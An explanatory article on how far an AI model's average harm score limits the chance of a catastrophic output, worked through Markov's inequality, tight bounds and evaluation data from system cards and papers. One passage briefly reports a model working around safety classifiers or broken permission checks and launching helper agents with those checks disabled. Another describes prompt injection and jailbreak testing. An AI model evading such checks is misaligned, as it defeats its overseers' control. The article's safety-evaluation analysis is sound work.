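# What an average harm rate says about the chance of a catastrophic AI output

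## Harm scores, their average and Markov's inequality

Markov's inequality is a theorem in probability theory that limits how often a quantity can be large when its average is small and it is never negative. For example, if nobody's income is negative, no more than a tenth of a population can earn ten times the average income or more. It carries the name of Andrey Markov, a Russian mathematician, but Markov's teacher, Pafnuty Chebyshev, had used it before him. It assumes very little about the quantity, so it also applies to the harm in an AI model's replies.

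AI companies measure how harmful a model's replies are before they release it. Testers send the model a large set of prompts, many of them requests for help with something dangerous, and a grader (a person or another AI model) scores each reply. The company averages the scores and often publishes the result in a system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities and risks.

Many people who read an average harm score care most about outcomes that barely show up in it, such as a reply with working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a system can perform very well on average while rare and severe failures stay hidden, and that the 0.1% of cases a model failed are more informative than its 99.9% score. This is a fair objection to treating a good average as proof of safety, but the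 average is still useful. If catastrophes get very high scores, each one raises the average, so a low average means there can be only a few of them. Markov's inequality gives an upper limit on their share of outputs.

### One scored output

In a single test, a tester draws a prompt at random from a pool, the model writes a reply, and a grader gives the reply a *harm score*. This score, written X, is a number, zero or more, that measures how harmful one output is. X is a random variable, which means that its value depends on chance. The prompt is chosen at random, and a language model normally picks its words partly at random too, so the same prompt can lead to different replies.

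The *distribution* of X is the complete account of which values it can take and how likely each one is. Its *expectation*, written E[X], is the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. If X is 1 with probability 0.02 and 0 with probability 0.98, then

E[X] = 1 × 0.02 + 0 × 0.98 = 0.02.

No single output scores 0.02. The figure is what the mean score would settle near if the tester kept going for long enough.

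In practice, the grader scores only some of the outputs the model could give. These scored outputs are a *sample*, and their mean harm score is the *measured average*. The *true average*, written μ, is the mean harm score over all outputs the model could give to prompts drawn as in the evaluation, so μ = E[X]. A lab can calculate the measured average exactly but can only estimate the true average, and chance in which outputs are sampled can make the estimate too high or too low.

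Now suppose a lab scores 10,000 outputs on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Of these, 9,800 score 0. The other 200 score 1, for small harms such as a refusal that lets slip a detail it should have left out. The lab reserves 1,000 for catastrophe. That makes 1,000 the *catastrophic threshold*, written a: the harm score at or above which an output counts as catastrophic. Nothing in the test came anywhere near it. The measured average is

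(200 × 1 + 9,800 × 0) / 10,000 = 0.02.

The lab wants to know the *catastrophe probability* p, the chance that one output scores at or above the catastrophic threshold.

### What companies publish

The lab in this example uses a graded score, with many possible values. The published figures mostly rest on something simpler, a yes/no score: 1 if the reply was harmful, 0 if it wasn't. The average of a yes/no score is just the share of harmful replies, since

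E[X] = 1 × P(X = 1) + 0 × P(X = 0) = P(X = 1).

So a company that publishes a harm rate is publishing an average harm score, whether or not it uses those words.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, has a typical example. Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted the share of replies that did not facilitate the requested harm. It did this twice. One run used the API, the interface through which programmers reach the model, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places ahead of a user's message). The other used the consumer site claude.ai, where Anthropic's own system prompt contains safety instructions. Subtracting the published shares from 100% gives the harm rates:

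| Model | Harm rate, API without a system prompt | Harm rate, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% (± 0.73) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% (± 0.16) | 1.46% (± 0.14) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% (± 0.15) | 0.80% (± 0.07) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% (± 0.21) | 0.46% (± 0.07) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.91% (± 0.20) | not available there |

Anthropic gives margins of error for these percentages but not the number of prompts. It measured them without the extra safeguards it runs in production, such as real-time probes, so the rates describe a less protected model than the one customers use. The figures are also one version old, since Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on November 9, 2026.

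The 5.33% rate is less alarming than it sounds because of what counted as harm. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 5 on the API mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make the injection safer. Many of the flagged replies discouraged drug use, but the grader still marked them down for procedural detail because Anthropic deliberately grades this test conservatively to see more kinds of failure. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it gives such replies the same score of 1 that a recipe for nerve gas would get.

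The same card gives sample sizes for other tests. A new test of influence operations runs 10 conversations for each of 16 scenarios, or 160 per model, and counts partial help toward a harmful outcome as harmful. The security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones (queries with both legitimate and harmful uses). The attacker got useful information for two of the dual-use queries and failed on the other 198, a success rate of 1% across all 200. Anthropic also monitors the model's work inside the company, and in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks or, very rarely, launching helper agents with those checks disabled.

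OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports averages of the same type. OpenAI tested indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. The model resisted 99.79% of the attacks, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. In tests where a user directly tries to override higher-priority instructions, the model resisted 99.99% of the time. OpenAI also accounts for severity to some extent. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison helps measure progress, but Markov's inequality requires an average, and "half as many" is a ratio between two models.

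### The inequality and its proof

Let X be a random variable that is never negative, and let a be any number above zero. Markov's inequality states that

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X] / a.

With harm scores, the left side is the catastrophe probability and the expectation is the true average, so

p ≤ μ / a.

The quantity μ/a is the *Markov bound*.

Suppose a million outputs have an average harm score of exactly 0.02, so their scores total 20,000. A catastrophic output scores at least 1,000, so at most 20 of the million can be catastrophic, or 1 in 50,000. The proof below uses the same reasoning with expectations in place of totals.

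1. Define I, the *indicator* of the event "X is at least a", as the number that equals 1 when X ≥ a and 0 when X < a.

2. Then a × I ≤ X, whatever happens. If X ≥ a, the left side is a, and X is at least a. If X < a, the left side is 0, and X is at least 0 because harm scores are never negative.

3. Take expectations of both sides: E[a × I] ≤ E[X]. If one quantity never exceeds another, its average can't exceed the other's average either.

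4. The number a is a constant, so E[a × I] = a × E[I]. And I is a yes/no variable, so its expectation is the probability of a yes: E[I] = P(X ≥ a). Hence a × P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X].

5. Divide both sides by a, which is allowed because a is above zero.

Abhishek, Maheshwari and Gujar (2019), in *Introduction to Concentration Inequalities*, prove the same result with an integral. They split the expectation into the parts below and above *a*, drop the part below, and replace every value in the part above with *a*. Their proof assumes that X has a smooth density. Harm scores are often whole numbers and have no such density, which is one reason to prefer the indicator.

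Both proofs lose information by counting scores below the threshold as 0 and scores above it as exactly a. Nothing is lost if the distribution's only values are 0 and a, which is why the average alone allows no tighter bound. The lab's sample is at the other extreme, because all 200 of its points come from outputs far below the threshold. The bound is therefore calculated entirely from harm that the proof counts as 0.

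If the true average were 0.02, the Markov bound would be

0.02 / 1,000 = 0.00002,

or 1 in 50,000. A skeptic could point out that other industries ask for a good deal more. Navaie mentions commercial aviation, where designers aim for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour, though the paper offers this as an analogy and warns against adopting it as a numerical target for AI. Purely to get a feel for the scale, a Markov bound of one in a billion per output would require a true average of 0.000001. The lab's 0.02 is 20,000 times higher. On the lab's scale, the required average amounts to a single minor harm in a million outputs with nothing worse among them.

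### When the inequality holds and when it is empty

Only step 2 of the proof requires that scores are never negative, but without that condition the bound can be far too low. Suppose a lab subtracts points for helpfulness, and 99 outputs in 100 score −10 and the other scores 1,000. The average is 0.1. Dividing by 1,000 gives a bound of 1 in 10,000, but the actual chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100. A lab that wants to subtract benefits from harms can fix this by adding 10 to every score, so that none is negative. The average becomes 10.1, the threshold becomes 1,010, and the bound becomes 1 in 100, which matches the actual chance.

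The true average also has to be finite. It always is on a scale that stops at 1,000. A score that counts deaths or dollars has no obvious ceiling, and its true average can be infinite. The Markov bound is then infinite too, so it doesn't limit the probability of a high score.

Markov's inequality has no other conditions. The same proof works for any shape of distribution, including scores that bunch at zero, form two humps or trail off slowly. The outputs don't need to be independent either, because the inequality concerns a single X. It holds whether the lab's 10,000 prompts were unrelated or were all rewordings of one request, although that difference greatly affects how well the lab knows μ.

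Because Markov's inequality assumes so little, its bound can be very loose. Abhishek and colleagues illustrate this with coin flips. The number of heads in n fair flips averages n/2, so by Markov's inequality the chance of getting heads at least three quarters of the time is at most (n/2)/(3n/4) = 2/3, however many flips there are. For 100 flips, the actual chance of 75 or more heads is about 3 in 10 million.

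The bound gives no information when the average is at or above the threshold. In another of their examples, people in a population weigh 100 pounds on average, so at most half of them weigh 200 pounds or more. For a threshold of 80 pounds, the bound is 100/80 = 1.25, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. Similarly, a test made up of very hard prompts might give an average harm score of 60. If catastrophe began at 50, the lab would learn nothing about p from that average.

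With a yes/no score, Markov's inequality holds but adds nothing to the harm rate. The highest score is 1, so the threshold has to be 1, and the bound is μ/1, which is the harm rate itself. For Fable 5.1 on the API, this means at most 5.33% of replies to such prompts are catastrophic. That already follows from the harm rate, because every catastrophic reply is also a harmful one.

Dividing the 5.33% by 1,000 gives 0.0000533, or about 1 in 18,800, but this figure is meaningless even if a catastrophe is a thousand times worse than a typical failure. On a yes/no scale, a catastrophic reply adds 1 to the total, the same as a careless remark about needles, so the total allows for as many catastrophic replies as careless remarks. To use a threshold of 1,000, a grader has to rescore the replies and give 1,000 to any that deserve it.

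### The choice of severity scale

How much a graded scale helps depends on how far apart it places minor harm and catastrophe. Take a scale with three values: 0 for harmless outputs, m for minor harm and a for catastrophe. Let q be the probability of minor harm. The true average is then μ = m × q + a × p, and dividing by a gives

μ / a = p + (m / a) × q.

The Markov bound is thus the probability of catastrophe plus the rate of minor harm times m/a. On a yes/no scale m equals a, so the bound includes the whole rate of minor harm. On the lab's scale m/a is 1/1,000, so minor harm at a rate of 2% adds only 0.00002. If the lab had given each minor harm 10 points, the same 200 outputs would have led to a bound of 1 in 5,000. Multiplying every score by the same constant doesn't change the bound, because a and μ change by the same factor.

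The lab can lower the Markov bound by making m smaller, and the inequality holds for every choice of m. But shrinking m reduces only the m × q term in the formula for μ and leaves the a × p term unchanged. If m is zero, the bound equals p exactly, so knowing the true average is the same as knowing the chance of a catastrophe. The difficulty is then in estimating μ, because a sample of 10,000 outputs with no catastrophe in it is a poor guide to the a × p term.

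The scale also determines which outputs count as catastrophic. Suppose a lab gives the maximum score to both a convincing phishing email (one that tricks people into giving up their passwords) and a recipe for a mass-casualty weapon. The Markov bound then limits the combined chance of the two, and the average doesn't show how that chance is split between them.

Giving phishing emails the same score as mass-casualty recipes also makes the lab's bound much weaker. If two of its 200 harmful outputs had been phishing emails scored at 1,000, the measured average would have been 0.2198. Treating that as the true average gives a bound of about 1 in 4,550 on the chance of an output scoring at least 1,000. The lab would have to use the same bound for mass-casualty recipes, even though the test produced none. If the same two emails were scored at 5 each, the average would be 0.0208 and the bound about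 1 in 48,000.

Any fixed maximum causes a milder version of this problem. An output that could help kill a thousand people and one that could help kill a million both score 1,000 if that is the scale's maximum.

Severity is also hard to express as one number. Anthropic rates the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, on four axes: how far the technique takes attackers beyond what they could already do, how many different tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. A grader who sees a single output could make a reasonable guess at the gain in capability, but couldn't tell how many other tasks the technique works on. A lab that scores outputs one at a time will either leave out such properties of the technique or have its graders guess them.

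### The lab's inference, premise by premise

The lab started with 200 minor harms in 10,000 outputs, and it would like to end with a statement about catastrophe in a model that people use. Written out in full, the argument is this:

1. **The harm score is never negative, and it separates catastrophe from lesser harm.** Every catastrophic output scores at least 1,000 and no lesser harm does. The lab controls this when it designs the scale, provided that its graders recognize a catastrophic output when they see one.

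2. **The lab knows the true average, and it is 0.02.** Strictly speaking, the lab knows that the measured average is 0.02. It would be enough to know that the true average is no higher than that.

3. **Prompts in deployment resemble prompts in the evaluation.** Companies often break this premise on purpose. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic." A test that is harder than ordinary use errs on the safe side for ordinary users. Someone determined to extract a weapon recipe may well write prompts that are harder still.

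4. **The claim concerns one output.** The bound limits the chance that a given output is catastrophic, and a widely used model produces a great many outputs.

**Conclusion:** the chance that one output of the deployed model is catastrophic is at most 0.02/1,000, or 1 in 50,000.

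## Why the average alone allows no tighter bound

A lab that knows only its model's true average can't prove a bound lower than the Markov bound of 1 in 50,000, because there is a possible model for which that bound is exactly right. In the coin-flip example, the actual probability was far below the Markov bound, but calculating it requires knowing that the coins are fair and the flips independent, which is much more information than the average number of heads.

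### The worst distribution with a given average

Take a true average μ that is below the catastrophic threshold a. Many distributions of harm scores have this average, and they differ in how often they produce a catastrophe. The question is how bad the worst of them is:

maximize P(X ≥ a) over all distributions with X ≥ 0 and E[X] = μ.

Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, study problems of this form. They call an upper bound *tight* if it holds for every distribution that fits the known facts and no lower number does. Under their definition it is enough for distributions to come as close to the bound as one likes. The Markov bound meets a stricter standard, because one distribution reaches it exactly. This is the *two-point distribution*, whose only values are zero and the catastrophic threshold:

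P(X = a) = μ/a

P(X = 0) = 1 − μ/a

A model could score a with probability μ/a and 0 the rest of the time. Its average would be a × μ/a = μ, and its catastrophe probability would be μ/a. On the lab's scale, this model scores 1,000 with probability 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000, and 0 otherwise. It is a counterexample to any claim that an average of 0.02 alone proves p is at most 1 in 60,000.

The lab's 1,000-point limit on its scale doesn't tighten the bound, since the two-point distribution has no values above 1,000. The formula requires an average below the threshold. Timpanaro (2021) notes in *A convex analysis approach to tight expectation inequalities* that the best bound in general is the smaller of μ/a and 1.

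*Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) explains the result with a seesaw. A plank is marked from 0 upward and pivots at μ. The goal is to spread one pound of play-dough along it so that the plank balances with as much dough as possible at or beyond the mark a. Dough on the right should sit exactly at a, because any farther out it would have more leverage and less of it could be balanced. Dough on the left should sit at 0, where it counterbalances the most because it is farthest from the pivot. With the lab's numbers, 0.00002 pounds sit 999.98 units to the right of the pivot and 0.99998 pounds sit 0.02 units to the left. The plank balances because weight times distance is 0.0199996 on both sides.

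The comparison with weights goes back to the original problem, which Han, Tao and colleagues (2018) quote in *Convex Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*. The task is to find the best possible limits on the weight of one segment of a rod of uneven density, given the rod's length, weight, center of mass and moment of inertia. The segment's weight corresponds to a probability, and the center of mass to the average. According to Bertsimas and Popescu, Chebyshev posed the problem without a proof in 1874 and Markov solved it ten years later. Han and colleagues also state that the worst case with one known average never needs more than two lumps of probability, and that each further known average may require one more.

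### The matching proof from above

The two-point distribution reaches the bound, so the average alone allows no tighter one. The proof of Markov's inequality in the previous section shows that no distribution exceeds the bound, and a variation of that proof also shows which distributions reach it.

Draw the indicator as a graph. It has height 0 for scores below a and height 1 from a onward. Now draw any straight line c + dx that stays on or above this graph for every score x ≥ 0. The average height of the line is c + dμ, whatever the distribution, and the average height of the indicator is p. Hence

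p ≤ c + dμ.

Every such line gives a valid bound, but most of these bounds are loose. A flat line at height 1 gives p ≤ 1. On the lab's scale, a line that starts at 0.5 and rises to 1 at a score of 1,000 gives p ≤ 0.50001.

To find the best line, note that it has to satisfy c ≥ 0 (at a score of 0) and c + da ≥ 1 (at a score of a). Some rearranging then gives

c + dμ = (μ/a)(c + da) + (1 − μ/a)c ≥ μ/a,

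with equality when c = 0 and d = 1/a. The best line is therefore x/a, and its bound is μ/a.

In optimization theory, finding the lowest line is the *dual* of finding the worst distribution. No distribution can have a catastrophe probability above the bound from any line, a result called weak duality. Here the worst distribution and the best line both give μ/a, so no distribution has a higher probability and no line gives a lower bound.

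The line also shows where the bound loses accuracy. Write I for the indicator, as before. The gap between the line and the indicator is X/a − I, and the average gap is

μ/a − p.

The gap is zero at scores of 0 and a and positive at every other score, so its average is zero only if the model produces no other scores. The average μ then fixes how often the model produces each of the two, so only the two-point distribution reaches the Markov bound. An output that scores 900 has a gap of 0.9 because it adds nearly as much to the average as a catastrophe but isn't one. A minor harm with a score of 1 has a gap of only 0.001, but in the lab's sample these small gaps account for the whole bound.

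### Three models with the same average

An average of 0.02 is compatible with every catastrophe probability from 0 up to 1 in 50,000. To see this, pick any p in that range and imagine a model that scores 1,000 with probability p, 1 with probability 0.02 − 1,000p, and 0 otherwise. Its average is

1,000p + (0.02 − 1,000p) = 0.02

for every choice of p.

Timpanaro's method shows this geometrically. It plots each score on the lab's scale at height 0 if the score is below 1,000 and at height 1 if it is 1,000. Averaging these points, weighted by the probability of each score, gives a point whose coordinates are the distribution's average and its catastrophe probability. That point lies in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1,000, 0) and (1,000, 1), whose sloping side is the line x/1,000 from the proof. At an average of 0.02, the triangle extends from height 0 to height 0.00002, so the catastrophe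 probability can be anywhere in that range.

Models with the same average harm score can differ in their chance of a catastrophic output. The *constant model* scores 0.02 on every output. The *minor-harm model* scores 1 on 2% of outputs and 0 on the others. The *catastrophe model* scores 1,000 once in 50,000 outputs and 0 otherwise. All three average 0.02 and so do the same total harm, but all of the catastrophe model's harm comes from a few outputs that could each help someone kill a great many people.

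Real models can also have nearly equal averages but different extremes. *SHARP* (2026), a study of social harms in language models, reports each model's mean risk and its average risk over its worst 5% of prompts, called CVaR95. Of two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean risk than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 versus 0.46) but a higher CVaR95 (3.78 versus 3.50).

Averaging over only the worst 5% of outputs is an improvement, but it is too coarse for catastrophes as rare as the lab's. The worst 5% average 0.02 in the constant model, and 0.4 in both the minor-harm model and the catastrophe model (where 0.00002 × 1,000 / 0.05 = 0.4). This statistic can't distinguish the last two models because they have the same overall average and all their harm falls within the worst 5%.

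### Safe, unsafe or undecided

Owhadi and colleagues use bounds like these to decide whether a system is safe enough, which they call the *certification problem*. It starts with a limit, ε, on the acceptable probability of failure. Engineers choose very different limits. In the examples that Owhadi and colleagues collect, ε is 0.05 for the collapse of soil embankments in surface mining and 0 for the seismic design of nuclear power plants.

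The next step is to consider every scenario that fits the available information and find the lowest and highest failure probabilities among them. There are three possible verdicts:

- If the highest probability is at most ε, the system is safe even in the worst case.
- If the lowest probability is above ε, the system is unsafe even in the best case.
- Otherwise some scenarios are safe and others may not be, and the information is insufficient to decide.

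If a lab knows only that its true average harm rate is 0.02, the probability of a catastrophic output could be as low as 0 or as high as 0.00002.

| Model | Catastrophe probability | Verdict from the average, ε = 1 in 10,000 | Verdict from the average, ε = 1 in 1 million | Verdict from the full distribution, ε = 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | safe | undecided | safe |
| Minor-harm | 0 | safe | undecided | safe |
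| Catastrophe | 1 in 50,000 | safe | undecided | unsafe |

The average is enough to certify all three models at the looser limit. At the stricter limit, it isn't enough to certify any of them, even though two never produce a catastrophe, or to show that the third is unsafe. Any average below the threshold is consistent with a catastrophe probability of 0, so a lab can use such an average to certify a model but not to prove that the model exceeds the limit.

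An undecided verdict sometimes means that the analyst used a looser inequality than necessary. Owhadi and colleagues show this with a Caltech experiment that fires steel balls at steel plates, where a shot fails if the ball doesn't pierce the plate. Suppose the analyst knows a range for the average hole size, and how much the plate's thickness, its angle and the ball's speed can each affect hole size. From these facts, McDiarmid's inequality, a standard tool, gives a failure probability of at most 66.4%, but the best possible bound is 43.7%. The analyst needs new information to go lower. With the exact formula for hole size, the bound falls to 37.9%.

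Markov's inequality already gives the best possible bound when only the average is known, so the lab needs a new fact about the model to change its verdict from "undecided" to "safe."

### Improved versions of Markov's inequality

A reader who looks through the recent literature might doubt that last claim, because mathematicians have published inequalities that are strictly stronger than Markov's. Ramdas and Manole (2023), in *Randomized and exchangeable improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's inequalities*, prove one that uses a random threshold. Draw a number U evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the harm score. Then

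P(X ≥ aU) = E[min(X/a, 1)] ≤ μ/a.

For a given score X, the chance that U is at most X/a is X/a, or 1 if X is larger than a. Averaging over X gives the middle expression, which can't exceed μ/a.

This is stronger than Markov's inequality because aU is lower than a, so the same limit applies to the probability of a broader event, which includes every catastrophe and some lesser harms. But the lab wants a tighter upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe, and this inequality doesn't give one.

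When scores can't exceed a, the randomized inequality is always an equality. The constant model reaches the random threshold when U is at most 0.00002. The minor-harm model reaches it when it scores 1 and U is at most 0.001, which has probability 0.02 × 0.001. The catastrophe model reaches it whenever it scores 1,000. The probability is 0.00002 for all three models, so the inequality can't show which one causes catastrophes.

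Random thresholds are useful in hypothesis testing, where a statistician chooses the threshold to limit false alarms. A lower threshold with the same limit on false alarms lets the test detect more real effects. A lab can't choose its threshold this way, because drawing a threshold of 250 at random wouldn't make a reply that scores 300 a catastrophe.

Ramdas and Manole also discuss a "smoothed" inequality, due to Huber, that seems to cut Markov's bound in half. It adds random noise B, spread evenly between −a and a, to the score:

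P(X + B ≥ a) ≤ μ/(2a).

The probability on the left is lower because, in the catastrophe model, the noise is negative half the time and pulls a catastrophe's score of 1,000 below the threshold.

Some improvements do lower the bound for the original event, but they need extra facts. Suppose the lab draws two outputs independently and asks whether their scores add up to at least 1,000. The average total is 0.04, so Markov's inequality gives 0.00004. Hoeffding and Shrikhande found the tight bound for two independent draws, which Meester (2018) quotes in *Extremal distributions for tail probabilities of sums of iid random variables*. With the lab's numbers it is

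2(μ/a) − (μ/a)² = 0.00004 − 0.0000000004.

Assuming the two outputs are independent lowers the bound by one part in 100,000. The worst case is again the two-point distribution, and the formula gives the chance that at least one of two outputs from the catastrophe model scores 1,000.

### How realistic the worst case is

The two-point distribution can seem artificial because it requires a model whose outputs each cause either no harm or the maximum harm, and most things that fail also fail in smaller ways.

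Language models are a more realistic example than most, since they often either refuse a harmful request or answer it. A model can also refuse a request almost every time without refusing it every time. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench through Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Of these, 4,923 produced no failure in five tries. In a separate run of 150 tries per prompt, 790 of those 4,923 produced at least one. The overall rate of unsafe replies was nearly the same in both runs, at 7.50% and 7.54%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also treats harmful replies to a given prompt as potentially rare events, which most safety evaluations don't measure.

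Some scoring rules push results toward two values as well. The StrongREJECT benchmark rates how convincing (c) and how specific (s) a reply is, each from 1 to 5, and computes

(1 − r)(c + s − 2)/8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Every refusal scores exactly 0, however much it gives away, and a fully convincing and specific answer scores 1.

Published scores show how close real replies come to the two-point shape. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to several small open models, 20 times each, and had another AI model judge whether each reply refused, helped partially or complied. Broadwater and Broadwater had a team member score 200 replies on a three-level scale and compared these scores with an AI judge's. The table converts both sets of scores to a harm scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, counting partial help as 0.5. With a threshold of 1, the Markov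 bound equals the average.

| Replies and grader | Score 0 | Score 0.5 | Score 1 | Markov bound on the share scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadwater and Broadwater, human grader | 52% | 5% | 43% | 45.5% |
| Broadwater and Broadwater, AI judge, same replies | 50% | 38.5% | 11.5% | 30.8% |
| Larsen, Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 10.9% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Larsen, Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 4.3% |

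The human's scores nearly all take one of two values, and the bound is only 2.5 percentage points too high. The bound is about twice the actual share for Llama and about four times the actual share for Qwen 3. These gaps are all small compared with the coin-flip example, where the bound was about 2 million times the actual probability.

The shape depends heavily on the grader, though. The AI judge put 77 of the 200 replies in the middle category, and the human put only 10 there. Most of the disagreement came from a label for replies that failed to refuse, which the comparison counted as 0.5. The human gave 57 of those 77 replies the worst score. Broadwater and Broadwater conclude that the label is a poor stand-in for medium harm.

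The bigger problem with using these figures to defend the worst case is that the top score on these scales means only that the model complied, and a model can comply fully with a request that matters little. In Larsen's data, requests for copyrighted material had the highest rate of full compliance, 45.9%, while prompts about self-harm had the most consistent responses. A copied passage from a novel would score far below 1,000 on the lab's scale. The data support the idea that models fail abruptly, but they don't show that those failures are catastrophic.

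Training can also move a model away from the two-point shape. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI method that trains a model on whether its answer is safe, instead of on whether to refuse or comply. OpenAI graded the remaining unsafe replies on four levels of severity. On malicious prompts, the training reduced the share of these replies that were high in severity and raised the share that were low. If such a model had the same true average as one with all-or-nothing failures, more of that average would come from minor harm, and p would be further below the bound.

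The exact worst case is probably rare in practice, and the lab's sample, with its 200 minor harms, doesn't look like it. But a distribution can differ somewhat from the worst case and still have a catastrophe probability close to the bound. If half of the true average comes from outputs that score 1,000, then p is half the Markov bound, or 1 in 100,000. To lower the bound a hundredfold, the lab would have to know that at least 99% of the true average comes from lesser harm. A model exactly at that threshold would cause minor harm in 1.98% of outputs and a catastrophe once in 5 million. In a test of 10,000 outputs, it would typically produce about 198 minor harms and no catastrophe, which is almost exactly what the lab saw.

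## What one more fact about the distribution buys

A lab that knows its model's true average is 0.02 can get below the Markov bound of 1 in 50,000 only by learning something else about the distribution of harm scores, such as their range, how quickly they become rarer as severity rises, or how widely they spread. Some of these facts would lower the bound enormously, but the ones that lower it most are hard to know without already knowing how often catastrophes happen. The true average is 0.02 and the catastrophic threshold is 1,000 throughout, except where stated.

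### The highest and lowest possible scores

As the previous section showed, a maximum score at or above the threshold doesn't lower the bound. A minimum score above zero does. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) reports an average harm score on a scale from 1 (the model refuses) to 5 (it complies fully). If a model refused everything, it would average 1, and Markov's inequality would still allow full compliance in 1/5 of replies. The fix is to subtract the minimum, ℓ, from both the average and the threshold:

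p ≤ (μ − ℓ)/(a − ℓ).

For an average of 1.2 on that scale, the bound falls from 24% to 5%. The lab's scale starts at 0, so its bound doesn't change.

### Scores that become rarer as severity rises

Suppose that more severe outputs are never more common than less severe ones. For a score that can take any value, this means that the density (the probability per point of score) never rises as the score increases. The bound then halves:

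p ≤ μ/(2a).

To prove this, start with a score spread evenly between 0 and some number h, which has an average of h/2. If h is above a, the share of scores at or above a is (h − a)/h. That share is at most h/(4a), because

h² − 4a(h − a) = (h − 2a)² ≥ 0.

The average is h/2, so h/(4a) is the average divided by 2a. If h is a or less, the chance of reaching the threshold is zero, so the bound holds in that case too.

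Any decreasing density is a mixture of even spreads like this one, because its graph can be cut into horizontal slabs that all start at 0 and have different widths. The mixture's average and its catastrophe probability are both weighted averages over the slabs, so the bound also holds for the mixture.

*Tail inequalities for restricted classes of discrete random variables* (Huber, 2021) shows that this upper bound can't be lowered for decreasing densities. The worst case is h = 2a. With the lab's numbers, such a model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2,000 with probability 0.00002 and are otherwise almost exactly 0. Half of that range is at or above 1,000, so p is very close to 1 in 100,000. For whole-number scores, the bound is μ/(2a − 1), which is almost the same here.

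An earlier proof, in Huber's (2018) *Halving the bounds for the Markov, Chebyshev, and Chernoff Inequalities using smoothing*, uses the random noise from the "smoothed" inequality in the previous section. A decreasing density has at least as much probability just below the threshold as just above it, so adding the noise moves at least as much probability up across the threshold as down across it. The limit of μ/(2a) therefore also applies to the original score.

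The worst case needs scores of up to 2,000, but the lab's scale stops at 1,000. If whole-number scores never become more likely as they rise, and 1,000 has probability p, then every lower score has probability at least p. The average is then at least

p × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) = 500,500p,

so p is at most 0.02/500,500, or about 1 in 25 million. The cap is worthless by itself, but here it makes the bound 250 times tighter.

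However, the assumption is least believable at the cap of 1,000. Every output that would otherwise have scored higher gets 1,000, so that score could easily be more common than 999. Graders also tend to use only a few values. If the lab's graders only give 0, 1 or 1,000, any chance of a catastrophe violates the assumption, because no output scores between 2 and 999.

There is also a question about the models themselves, since a model that either refuses or complies fully may produce few outputs of middling severity. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, put 726 adversarial prompts to eight models from four developers and collected 82,256 human ratings of the replies. Four of the models show the range of results:

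| Model | Not at all harmful | Mildly | Moderately | Very | Extremely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | 13.9% | 7.2% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | 11.0% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 4.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| Pixtral 12B | 37.6% | 9.0% | 15.8% | 15.1% | 22.5% |

The shares fall at every step only for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They rise at least once for the other six models, and for Pixtral 12B "extremely harmful" is the most common rating after "not at all harmful."

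Training may explain some of the difference. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which penalizes severe violations more than mild ones. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3, an older model that OpenAI had trained to either refuse or comply. A decreasing density is more plausible for a model trained this way.

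However, the shares in five categories don't show whether the density falls as harm increases. Density is probability per point, and "extremely harmful" might cover hundreds of points on the lab's scale while "mildly harmful" covers ten. GPT-4o's density could then be falling even though its shares rise. GPT-5's shares fall, but they don't show how the density behaves inside the top category, where any catastrophes would be. The assumption only halves the bound, which is a small improvement given how hard the assumption is to check.

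### The variance

The *variance*, σ², is the average squared distance between a score and the true average. If the lab knows it, *Cantelli's inequality* gives

p ≤ σ² / (σ² + (a − μ)²).

This is Markov's inequality applied to a square, a technique that *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) also uses to derive Chebyshev's inequality. Pick any number c that is zero or more. Whenever X is at least a, the square (X − μ + c)² is at least (a − μ + c)². The average of that square is σ² + c², so Markov's inequality gives

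p ≤ (σ² + c²) / (a − μ + c)².

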